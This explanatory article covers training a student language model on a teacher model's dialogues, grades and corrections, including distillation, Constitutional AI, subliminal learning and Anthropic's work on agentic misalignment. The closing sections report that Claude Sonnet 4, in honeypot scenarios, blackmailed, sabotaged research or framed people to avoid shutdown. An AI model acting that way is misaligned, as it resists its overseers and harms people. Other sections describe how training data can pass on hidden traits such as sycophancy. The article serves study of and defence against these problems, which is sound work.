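# Training a Student Model on a Teacher Model's Dialogues, Grades and Corrections, and Keeping the Teacher Up to Date

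## Teachers, students and the three kinds of training data

In machine learning, a teacher is a model that supplies training data for another model, the student. The teacher may be a larger model, an older one, or the same model given more information. Developers use teachers because good examples and careful judgements are slow and expensive to get from people, while a model can produce hundreds of thousands of them. Teachers are used to train skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as conduct, such as when to refuse a request, what to disclose and how to disagree with a user. For conduct, a document such as a constitution, model specification or rubric usually describes how the student should behave, and the teacher produces training data based on it.

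The training data are dialogues, grades and corrections, and one example can show all three. A man is selling a house whose cellar floods most springs, and a buyer has written to ask about damp. The seller asks an AI model for a reply that will hide the flooding. The student, early in its training, drafts a friendly letter that says, truthfully but misleadingly, "The cellar has been dry all summer."

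A teacher can ignore that draft and write its own answer, which declines to hide the flooding and offers a letter that discloses it and mentions the pump. The request and this answer form a training dialogue. The teacher can instead grade the student's draft, giving it 2 out of 10 or ranking it below another draft from the same student. Or it can correct the draft, keeping the greeting and the paragraph about the garden but replacing the sentence about the summer with one that admits the spring floods. A comment such as "true since June, but the buyer will conclude that the cellar stays dry" also counts as a correction.

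### What training changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a prefix, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the response it has written so far, and computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. The model draws one token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the computation. After "The cellar has been", the student might give "dry" a probability of 0.6 and "flooded" 0.01 (the numbers are invented). The probability of a whole letter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a shift in the probabilities at a few positions can change what the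 buyer learns from the letter.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both change these probabilities. SFT takes a response from another source and, at each position, raises the probability of the response's next token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that the update is stronger for tokens the student was less likely to produce. Training on the teacher's letter therefore has little effect on "Dear" and a strong effect on "floods".

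In RL, the student samples responses and a grader scores each one. The update then makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The feedback is sparse because each training episode carries a fixed amount of information, however many tokens the response contains. A grade of 2 for a two-hundred-word letter does not identify the sentence at fault. The student learns to avoid that sentence only over many letters, some with it and some without.

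SFT and RL also tend to differ in who wrote the text. RL usually uses on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the current student. SFT usually uses off-policy data, which are responses from any other source, including the teacher, people and earlier versions of the student. Thinking Machines compares on-policy RL to playing chess without a coach and being told only who won. It compares imitating a teacher to watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions a novice seldom reaches.

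That mismatch is the main weakness of off-policy data. The teacher's letter never contains "dry all summer", so it doesn't show how to continue after those words. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the concern to older research on imitation learning. If a learner makes a small error $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states, its total error over $n$ steps can in the worst case grow on the order of $\epsilon n^2$, so the bound is a hundred times as large for a response ten times as long. A student may well recover from a slip in a short letter, but the danger is greater in long chains of reasoning.

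Dialogues are off-policy data, while the teacher usually grades on-policy data. Corrections fall between the two. A correction starts from the student's own mistake, but the teacher writes the replacement words, so the revised text is, strictly speaking, off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token of a response the student wrote, which combines detailed feedback with on-policy text.

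On-policy data also becomes outdated. If the student writes a letter on Monday and keeps training, the letter is off-policy by Friday. The teacher can grade it again, but as Song and Zheng point out, a new score doesn't update the range of situations that the old responses cover.

### The training loop

Most training of this kind runs in rounds. The developers give the student a large set of requests, including the cellar letter, and collect one or more responses to each. The teacher grades or corrects those responses, or writes dialogues on the topics where the responses went wrong. The developers update the student by SFT, RL or both. Then they check whether the teacher still helps and start the next round.

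Each update changes what the student writes, and therefore what the teacher has to judge in the next round. A teacher that judged the student's clumsy early drafts well may do worse with its more polished later ones. A team that trains only on dialogues written in advance can skip the collection step, but it won't know much about which mistakes its student still makes.

The teacher's own grades are a poor substitute for the check, because they measure how well the student's responses suit the teacher, which is what RL optimises for. The check is still the step that a busy team is most likely to skip, partly because the grades seem to serve the same purpose. A sounder check uses requests kept out of training and a judgement that does not come from the teacher, such as people's ratings or, for code, the result of running it. If the grades have risen over a round but the outside judgement has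 not improved, another round with the same teacher is unlikely to help.

### From distillation to constitutions

The method began as a way to make models smaller. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had shown that one small model could learn what a large ensemble had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called it distillation. An ordinary label gives only the right answer, whereas a trained network also assigns probabilities to the wrong ones. It gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. Those ratios carry information about how the network generalises. Hinton and colleagues raised the softmax temperature, which made the small probabilities larger, and trained the small network to match the resulting probabilities at the same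 temperature. After training, they set the small network's temperature back to 1.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. When the researchers removed every 3 from the data used for distillation, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted a single bias term.

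The comparison of 146 errors with 74 somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had no regularisation (techniques that curb overfitting), while the large network had a good deal. Ordinary regularisation might have closed part of the gap. The speech recognition experiment is a cleaner test. A network trained in the usual way classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten such networks raised this to 61.1%. One network of the same size, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%.

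In a language model, the possible answers are the possible next tokens. The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities at each position, or it can train on text the teacher has written, which does not require access to the probabilities. Training on a teacher's dialogues is the second kind of distillation.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the idea to how a model behaves. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. They started with a model that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it also complied with harmful requests.

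Their critique-and-revision stage had this model revise its own responses. In the example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model is then given a prewritten instruction to identify whatever is harmful in that response, and it writes that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It is next instructed to rewrite the response, and the new version advises against the plan. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random for each revision and collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, most of them model-written. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixing in ordinary helpful responses to preserve helpfulness.

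The researchers judged from their own reading that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, but many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. In large models, revisions made without a critique scored about as well as those made with one.

In the AI-ranking stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model received both responses and a principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question about which response was better. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to each option to train a preference model, which scores individual responses. The preference model then graded responses during RL. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so AI labels replaced human ones only for harmlessness.

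Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback, and it almost never evaded a sensitive question. But the comparison favoured it, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an engaged response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, whereas the older labels used in training from human feedback had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to hostile prompts. This is an early case of teacher hacking, in which a student scores well with the teacher without getting better at what its developers wanted it to learn.

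Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), a long document that explains its reasons. Askell and Carlsmith describe it there as the final authority on how Claude should behave and say that all other training should be consistent with it. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later versions, so one Claude model can be the teacher of the next. The announcement does not give the quantities involved or explain how people check the results. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science blog that it now aligns Claude using synthetic documents that accord with the constitution, SFT on good responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of RL environments. All three reduced misbehaviour in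 test scenarios unlike the training data.

### Four problems that look alike

Bai and colleagues wrote that supervision by AI can work if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with what the developers intend. When training goes wrong, developers usually see the student stop improving or improve at something they did not want, whatever the cause. The remedy depends on which of four problems they have.

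A **stale teacher** is a fixed teacher that has stopped helping because the student has changed. Suppose that after several rounds every letter the student writes discloses the flooding, and the teacher gives every letter a 9. The grades may be fair, but RL depends on differences between the grades, and there are none left. Harder requests or a more discerning teacher might restore them.

**Teacher drift** here means that the teacher's supervision moves away from the intended target as training proceeds. Some authors also use the term for any change in a teacher whose weights move during training, or for the growing distance between a fixed teacher and a moving student. A teacher can change a great deal without drifting in the sense used here, if its judgements still fit the written standard. Developers sometimes replace the teacher with a copy of the latest student, and each copy may be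 a little more lenient than the last, until "dry all summer" earns a 7. To detect this, they can keep a fixed set of old letters that people have already graded and have each new teacher grade them again.

A **misled teacher** applies a sound standard but makes an error on a particular piece of text. Suppose the student's letter begins "Now that the cellar is waterproof", which the seller never claimed. A teacher that takes this as fact may approve the next sentence, which assures the buyer that the flooding is over. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a mistaken prefix. If the same teacher judges correctly once the invented fact is removed, the prefix caused the error, and a newer teacher may not fix it.

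With **concept divergence**, the teacher and student apply the same word to different cases. The student's "honest" might exclude only false statements, while the teacher's also excludes false impressions. The two would agree about nearly every letter but disagree about the one that says "dry all summer". The checks for drift and for a misled teacher could both miss this, because neither model needs to have changed and the letter contains no factual error that could mislead the grading. To detect it, the developers have to give both models the same borderline cases and compare how they sort them.

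The written standard may draw the line somewhere else again. Askell and Carlsmith count technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception when Claude uses them to create a false impression. But their honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts on its own behalf. They treat whether Claude should help a seller deceive a buyer as a question about avoiding harm. A teacher that marks the letter down as "dishonest" has therefore given a reasonable grade for the wrong reason under this standard. One such grade does no harm, but thousands could produce a student that refuses to write a one-sided persuasive essay, which is not lying under the constitution.

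Divergence between teacher and student can also turn into drift in the supervision. If the developers promote a student with the narrow sense of "honest" to be the next teacher, and train a copy of it as the new student, the two will agree about the cellar letter, but the supervision will now use the narrow sense.

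## Choosing the teacher and knowing what else it passes on

A team that makes its latest student the next teacher may be choosing it without comparing it with other models. It helps to compare candidates first on whether they can do the task, then on how similar they are to the student, then on how they behave, and finally on how much of their output the developers can see. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Taught You That?* that distilling a proprietary model may violate its provider's terms of service, so those terms can rule out a candidate at the start.

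### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

A teacher must be able to do the task, because the student will learn its mistakes too. Beyond that, a teacher's capability is a poor guide to how well its students will do. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of nine teachers on three sets of mathematics problems, then trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on each teacher's answers. They used only questions that all nine teachers had answered correctly, to keep wrong answers out of the comparison. More accurate teachers still did not consistently produce more accurate students.

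This design sets aside one real advantage of a strong teacher, which is that it can answer hard questions that a weaker one gets wrong. The result concerns how well a correct answer teaches. Hu and colleagues argue that two correct answers to the same question can require quite different changes to the student's weights. They call the size of this change the learning cost and estimate it from a single pass of the student over the text:

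$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ is the average negative log-probability the student gives the answer's tokens, so it is high when the answer is unlike what the student would write. $d_Q$ is the same quantity for the question. $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are averages of the student's normalised internal activations over the answer and the question, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. In each round, the method ranks the correct answers to a question by $S$, picks one at random from the fifth with the lowest $S$ and trains the student on it. It then recomputes the scores, since an answer that had a high $S$ before the training may have a low one afterwards.

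For the mathematics problems, the researchers pooled answers from 30 teachers. Averaged over six tests, the method beat the best rival by 3.19, 3.31 and 3.48 points for students with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the smallest student scored 45.0%, compared with 37.7% using the best rival. None of the seven rivals, which were other ways of selecting data or teachers, simply used the most accurate teacher, so the gains do not show how much a team loses by doing that. On the two tests of instruction following, a single model wrote all the candidate answers, so those results provide no evidence about choosing between teachers.

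A team with several teachers can therefore choose among their answers one question at a time. But someone has to check the answers first, which in mathematics means checking whether they are right. For the cellar letter, the easiest answer to learn may be the one closest to the student's current evasive draft, and a team that selected only for ease of learning would teach the student very little.

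A teacher can also be too good for its student, an effect known as the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed a simple rule from experiments with two older model families: the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's, and is about two and a half times as large. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's cross-entropy, which is its average negative log-probability on held-out text and is lower for a better model. Their law has this form:

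$$L_S = L_T + h\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the cross-entropies of the student and the teacher, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor $h$ grows as the teacher improves, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because its predictions are harder for the student to match. As the teacher improves, the student therefore gets better up to a point and then gets worse.

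The teacher's size and amount of training data affect the student only through $L_T$. The proportional rule of 2023 is therefore a special case that holds when each teacher has trained on the most efficient amount of data for its size. A larger student, or one with more training tokens, can benefit from a better teacher, so the teacher that works best in a short trial may be too weak for the full run.

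Busbridge and colleagues also found that if developers have to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training gives a better student for the same computing power. All of these results concern students that learn to predict English web text from the teacher's full probabilities. The constants would not carry over to training a model's conduct, but a teacher might still be too capable for its student.

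### Similarity to the student

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that for on-policy distillation to work, the teacher and student need compatible thinking patterns, and the teacher needs to offer something that the student's training has not already covered.

They measured compatibility with an overlap ratio. At each position in the student's response, they listed each model's $k$ most probable next tokens and computed the share that appeared on both lists. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers, a finished chat model and a pretrained model that they had trained further with RL. The teachers had roughly similar scores in mathematics, but the RL-trained one began with a higher overlap with the student and produced the better student. The overlap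 ratios later converged, but the difference in the students' scores remained.

One experiment tested for new knowledge by comparing two 7-billion-parameter teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The first teacher came from the same training pipeline as the student and helped only a little, despite scoring higher than the student. The second was the same 7-billion-parameter model after further RL, and it helped much more. The student also closed a larger fraction of the gap between itself and the second teacher, so the larger gain wasn't due only to that teacher's higher scores.

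In one experiment, researchers took a small model that RL had already improved and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost nearly everything it had gained. They then tried a larger, 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher, and the student fell to about the same level, even though this teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. Choosing the larger model for its scores would therefore have made the student worse.

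The two conditions are in tension, since a teacher very similar to the student may have nothing to add. The best teachers in these comparisons were models related to the student that had received further training. Li and colleagues found that if only a dissimilar teacher is available, SFT on its responses before on-policy distillation can raise the overlap and make a failing run succeed. Their evidence comes from mathematics, and a high overlap in likely tokens does not show that two models agree about what counts as honest.

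### Behaviour and access

SFT on a teacher's text also passes on turns of phrase and some of the teacher's sentence structure, which nobody meant to teach. Wadhwa and colleagues trained small students on the outputs of five teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing vocabulary barely helped. A simple classifier that used short sequences of parts of speech was right about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

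A student that picks up its teacher's grammar may also pick up a habit of flattery or needless warnings, so developers should examine a candidate teacher's behaviour beyond the subject it will teach. This is easier with a model they already know well, and developers often use their own, as Anthropic did when it chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write training data.

The last consideration is access, which limits what kinds of training are possible.

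| What the developers can see | What they can do with it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Use the teacher's dialogues, grades and corrections | How probable the teacher found other wordings |
| The probability of each token the student chose | Score every token of the student's response | Which token would have been better |
| The probabilities of a few likely tokens | Compare several alternatives at each position | Everything outside the short list |
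| The full distribution | Compare every token in the vocabulary | Nothing at that position, but the memory needed is large |

The gap in the second row can matter because the student may just replace one evasion with another. Suppose the student writes "The cellar has been dry", and the teacher considers "dry" unlikely. As Song and Zheng explain, an update based on that token alone lowers the logit of "dry" and raises every other token's logit in proportion to the probability the student already gives that token. If the student gives "fine" a probability of 0.2 and "flooded" 0.01, the logit of "fine" rises twenty times as much as that of "flooded".

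Full access is not always necessary. In Li and colleagues' successful runs, the tokens that were likely under both models held 97% to 99% of the probability, and training on those tokens alone worked as well as training on the student's whole short list of likely tokens. A short list is riskier when the teacher gives high probability to a token the student would hardly ever use, which is common when the aim is to change the student's behavior.

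### Subliminal learning

So far, what passes from teacher to student is at least present in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and collaborators reported that a student can also acquire a trait from data that have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, and others have since repeated the experiment, which usually goes like this:

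1. The researchers give a model a standing instruction, called a system prompt, such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. This copy is the student.
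5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student often names cats much more than it did before, although no one could find a reference to cats in the numbers. Cloud's group also passed on misaligned behaviour. They found the effect when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning instead of numbers, and when it got its trait from fine-tuning rather than from an instruction.

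The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. A likely reason is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, and the student adjusts its weights to match. In a copy of the same model, that adjustment can also favour cats, but in an unrelated model the same numbers are associated with other things.

The student may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, cities and animals, and measured how much the student's probability of each possible answer rose. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. These gains are relative to the untrained student, so the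 other answer did not necessarily become the student's favourite. But a team that tests only for the exact trait it fears could miss a related one.

### A steering direction or an artifact of LoRA

Two accounts published in 2026 seem to disagree about what is going on. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. They ran the same model on many prompts $x$, once with the instruction about the trait and once with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in its activations $h$:

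$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

Adding such a vector to a model's activations is called steering. The researchers calculated a similar vector for the student, $v_{\text{student}}$, from the change fine-tuning had made. During training, the student's activations moved steadily in the direction of $v_{\text{teacher}}$, while those of a student trained on ordinary numbers barely did.

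Blank and colleagues then tested whether these directions cause the effect. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote numbers, but kept the instruction about cats, students trained on the numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the instruction and steered the teacher with the vector instead, students acquired the trait. Undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ in the student removed more than half of the trait. They acknowledge that this leaves a fair amount unexplained.

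Their account also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. Of the 16 animals they tried, students generally picked up a preference for the same ones that steering could make a model prefer. For four animals, neither steering nor training on the numbers had any effect. The account fits differences between models too. A vector taken from one model made that model's number sequences easier to predict, but did so much less reliably for another model's sequences.

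Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reach a more dismissive conclusion. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow. Their shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

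The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student trained with the default prompt of its model family named wolves 50.4% of the time when the researchers questioned it under the same prompt. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the baseline of 8.9%. When the researchers switched the correction on at only one word of the prompt, the model's own name, most of the effect returned.

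These findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of traits when they trained all the weights, and Nief and colleagues found that at low ranks one main direction in the correction could produce most of the effect. One account describes how a trait transfers and the other describes when, but neither explains everything. Cloud's group got its strongest and most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service, and the company does not disclose how that service trains them.

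Experiments by Hu, Koyejo and Potts count against taking the word "artifact" to mean that the data are harmless. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that would make a model likely to produce the data. It optimises a string of artificial tokens, has the model put them into words, and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting prompt named the teacher's animal. The method also worked on data from teachers whose students barely changed.

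The trait was therefore in the data, but the students had not acquired it through the usual training. When the researchers trained only each student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into activations, the same students began to pick up the trait. This method doesn't use LoRA, so LoRA cannot be the only way to transfer the trait. A student that shows no sign of a trait after one kind of training might still acquire it from the same data through another.

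### The price of a related teacher

A student model learns more easily from a related teacher, but it may also pick up more unintended traits. This trade-off is an inference from separate experiments. Li and colleagues measured skill in mathematics and did not look for unintended traits. Experiments on subliminal learning measured those traits, with little attention to skill. Nobody seems to have measured both for the same pairs of models.

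The trade-off matters less if the developers are content for the student to resemble the teacher in general, because hidden inheritance then does little harm. The danger is greater when the teacher is a relative of the student with an odd instruction or some unusual training. Suppose a team tells a copy of the student to play a ruthless estate agent so that it can write realistic requests from sellers. If the copy also writes arithmetic exercises under that instruction, and the team trains the student on them, the student might pick up some of the agent's character. It is safer to remove the instruction before generating unrelated data.

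A teacher unrelated to the student can still pass on unwanted traits. Hu, Koyejo and Potts instructed a small model to be extremely sycophantic and had it score a public set of 740,000 pairs of responses. They kept the 25,000 pairs in which the instruction most increased the model's preference for the response already marked as better. Training on those pairs made that model and four unrelated models more sycophantic, even though the teacher had written none of the responses. Using a teacher from a different model family may therefore help less when the teacher selects or ranks data than when it writes the data.

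### Checking a candidate

Most of these problems take less effort to find before the main training run. The developers can start by giving each candidate difficult cases from the written standard and questions on subjects it won't be teaching, then have people read the answers. A candidate that writes excellent letters about damp but agrees with everything the user says is a poor teacher of conduct, even if its benchmark scores are high.

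The next step is a small trial with the actual student. The developers choose requests that every candidate handles acceptably, train a separate copy of the student on each candidate's responses, and compare the copies using judgements that don't come from any of the candidates. A weaker model and a close relative of the student are worth including, since either might turn out to be the best teacher. The trial should also include some hard requests that only the strongest candidate can handle, or it will miss that candidate's main advantage. If token probabilities are available, the overlap ratio gives an early warning of a failing run. In Li and colleagues' successful runs it rose from 72% to 91%, while in the failing ones it stayed flat.

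To look for hidden traits, the developers can compare two copies of the student, one trained on the candidate's data and the other on similar data from a different source. They should ask both copies about topics absent from the data, including traits closely related to any they are worried about. They should ask under the system prompt used in training and under others, because a test with the wrong prompt could have missed most of the preference for wolves. They should also repeat the comparison with more than one batch of data, because Nief and colleagues found that results varied more with the batch of numbers the teacher happened to write than with the randomness of training.

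Reading the data will not replace this test, even if a capable model does the reading. Hu, Koyejo and Potts showed a recent OpenAI model samples of the numbers and had it propose prompts that might explain them, and it never named the animal in 20 attempts. SALVE does better, and developers can run it on the student itself, since they have its weights. They should also run it on ordinary data to see what it reports when there is nothing to find, because it sometimes invents details. One prompt it recovered from the sycophancy data included a remark about carbohydrates. Its inventors have tried it only on data they knew contained a hidden trait, so finding nothing in a candidate's data is weak evidence that the data contain no such trait.

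## Generating aligned dialogues

Once a team has chosen a teacher, it can have the teacher write dialogues that show the behaviour it wants. Anthropic found that just checking that the assistant behaves well in every dialogue achieved surprisingly little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company tried and what worked better.

The work began with a fault in the Claude 4 models called agentic misalignment. Researchers test for it with fictional scenarios called honeypots, in which a model works on its own with email and other tools. The model learns that someone is about to shut it down, or that a rival system threatens its goal, and it comes across an unethical way to prevent this. In one scenario, the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair, and some models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average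 of 22% of runs across three honeypots that Kutasov and colleagues used, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in conduct consisted of chats with a user in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

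### Good behaviour without good reasons

The researchers first trained on scenarios with temptations much like those in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, collected responses, and used a language model as a judge to discard any in which the assistant gave in. They then ran SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or some 30 million tokens. Despite the similarity to the tests, this training lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

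Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave when it acts on its own. The judge had an easier task because it only had to decide whether the assistant had taken the bait. A preference model trained on chats may favour a thorough, well-organised response over one that deals seriously with the ethical problem. Both filters only select from existing responses, so neither can add an explanation of why sabotage would be wrong if no response contains one.

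In the next experiment, the researchers changed Claude's responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt while it generated them. They removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to people. SFT on the resulting transcripts reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%. Increasing the data from 30 million to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

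The developers remove the instruction because the student should behave this way without being told to. The experiments on subliminal learning also removed the instruction, but here the developers want the student to inherit the trait, and the trait is visible in the text.

Two of the published transcripts show what the instruction changed. In one, written without the instruction, an assistant that manages boat repairs could sabotage a competing system. It declines, but spends most of its analysis on its goals and the rival's dangerous record. In the other, written with the instruction, an assistant could falsify performance data. It also declines, but first works through why falsifying records would be wrong and how it could object openly to an unfair comparison. A filter based only on the final decision would rate the two equally. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly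 8,000 transcripts in each set and found much the same pattern, so the amount of data does not explain the difference in results.

They also tried the reverse by putting an instruction to stop at nothing, which makes Claude behave worse, before well-behaved responses during training. This reduced misalignment further, presumably because the student learned to behave well even under a prompt that encouraged bad behavior.

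### One dialogue in six steps

Training on scenarios that resemble a test makes the test less informative, so Kutasov and colleagues looked for data that would improve the results without resembling the test. Their best set was "difficult advice", dialogues in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Usually, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data. Claude Opus 4 was more capable but also more prone to agentic misalignment.

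An invented dialogue shows how the process works:

1. The developers divide the constitution into short sections, so that each group of prompts can deal with one. This dialogue comes from a section about not undermining people's oversight. Claude lists principles that bear on the fault, such as not evading a check just because it is slow.
2. Claude invents a situation with fairly high stakes. An employee of an estate agency wants to tell a buyer that the cellar floods before the buyer signs on Friday. A manager has to approve such letters, but he is away until Monday. The employee knows his password.
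3. Claude turns the situation into a system prompt and a user message. The draft message begins "Hi there, my name is Margaret and I work at a medium-sized estate agency" and takes four tidy paragraphs to reach the question.
4. Claude reviews the draft with guidance from the developers, who had noticed that the users in these prompts often introduced themselves by name and gave far more background than real people do. The new message reads "manager's away til monday and he has to ok the letter about the cellar flooding. buyer signs friday. i've got his password, can i just approve it?"
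5. Claude answers this message with an added instruction to follow the constitution. The answer is acceptable but thin. It points out that using someone else's password breaks company policy and recommends waiting until Monday, by which time the buyer will have signed.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer. The new version agrees that the buyer ought to know before signing. It explains that anyone who later read the file would believe the manager had checked the letter, when he hadn't. It suggests phoning him, finding out who approves letters in his absence, or asking to postpone the signing.

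The student trains on the message from step 4 and the answer from step 6, without the added instruction.

The researchers then left out individual steps to see which mattered. The table shows the share of honeypot runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
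| Test-like scenarios, with the best added instruction | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with an added instruction and more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the prompts (step 4) | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the answers (step 6) | not given | 19% |

Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The advice data also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than those tests.

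Nearly all of the benefit depended on rewriting the answers. Without that step, the student still trained on sensible advice about ethical dilemmas but did little better than before any of this training, so the subject of the dialogues cannot be what made them effective. The difference between 1% and 2% when the researchers skipped step 4 was within the margin of error, so the more natural wording may not have helped on these tests.

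An added instruction was enough to make the test-like scenarios effective, but the advice dialogues also had one and hardly worked without the rewrite. This could be because the advice set was about a tenth of the size, or because the instructions differed. A team that copies the method should run its own comparison before deciding that either the instruction or the rewrite is unnecessary.

The teacher and student were also the same model. Sonnet 4 could already write the better answers when given the right section of the constitution and a draft to improve. Training made it more likely to write such answers without being given the section or a draft. A team can therefore get a large improvement without a stronger teacher if the model can already behave as desired and the written standard is clear enough to guide the rewriting.

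### Documents and stories

Dialogues are a poor way to teach a student what the written standard contains. To teach this, Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model (one that has only been pretrained) on machine-written text that looks like ordinary pretraining data. A short round of SFT on general chats then teaches the model to hold a conversation.

Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and open-ended discussions about the constitution. The instructions allowed Claude to criticise the constitution in some documents, but prohibited invented facts about the rest of the world, because the student might believe them. They also prohibited examples of Claude behaving badly.

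To compare documents with dialogues directly, the researchers turned each document into a chat by having Claude write a question that the document, lightly reworded, answered. In tests, models trained on the documents recalled facts better and made up fewer than models trained on the chats. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and that chats mainly teach it how to use those facts. If an assistant in a chat confidently states things the model has never come across, the model may learn that assistants make things up.

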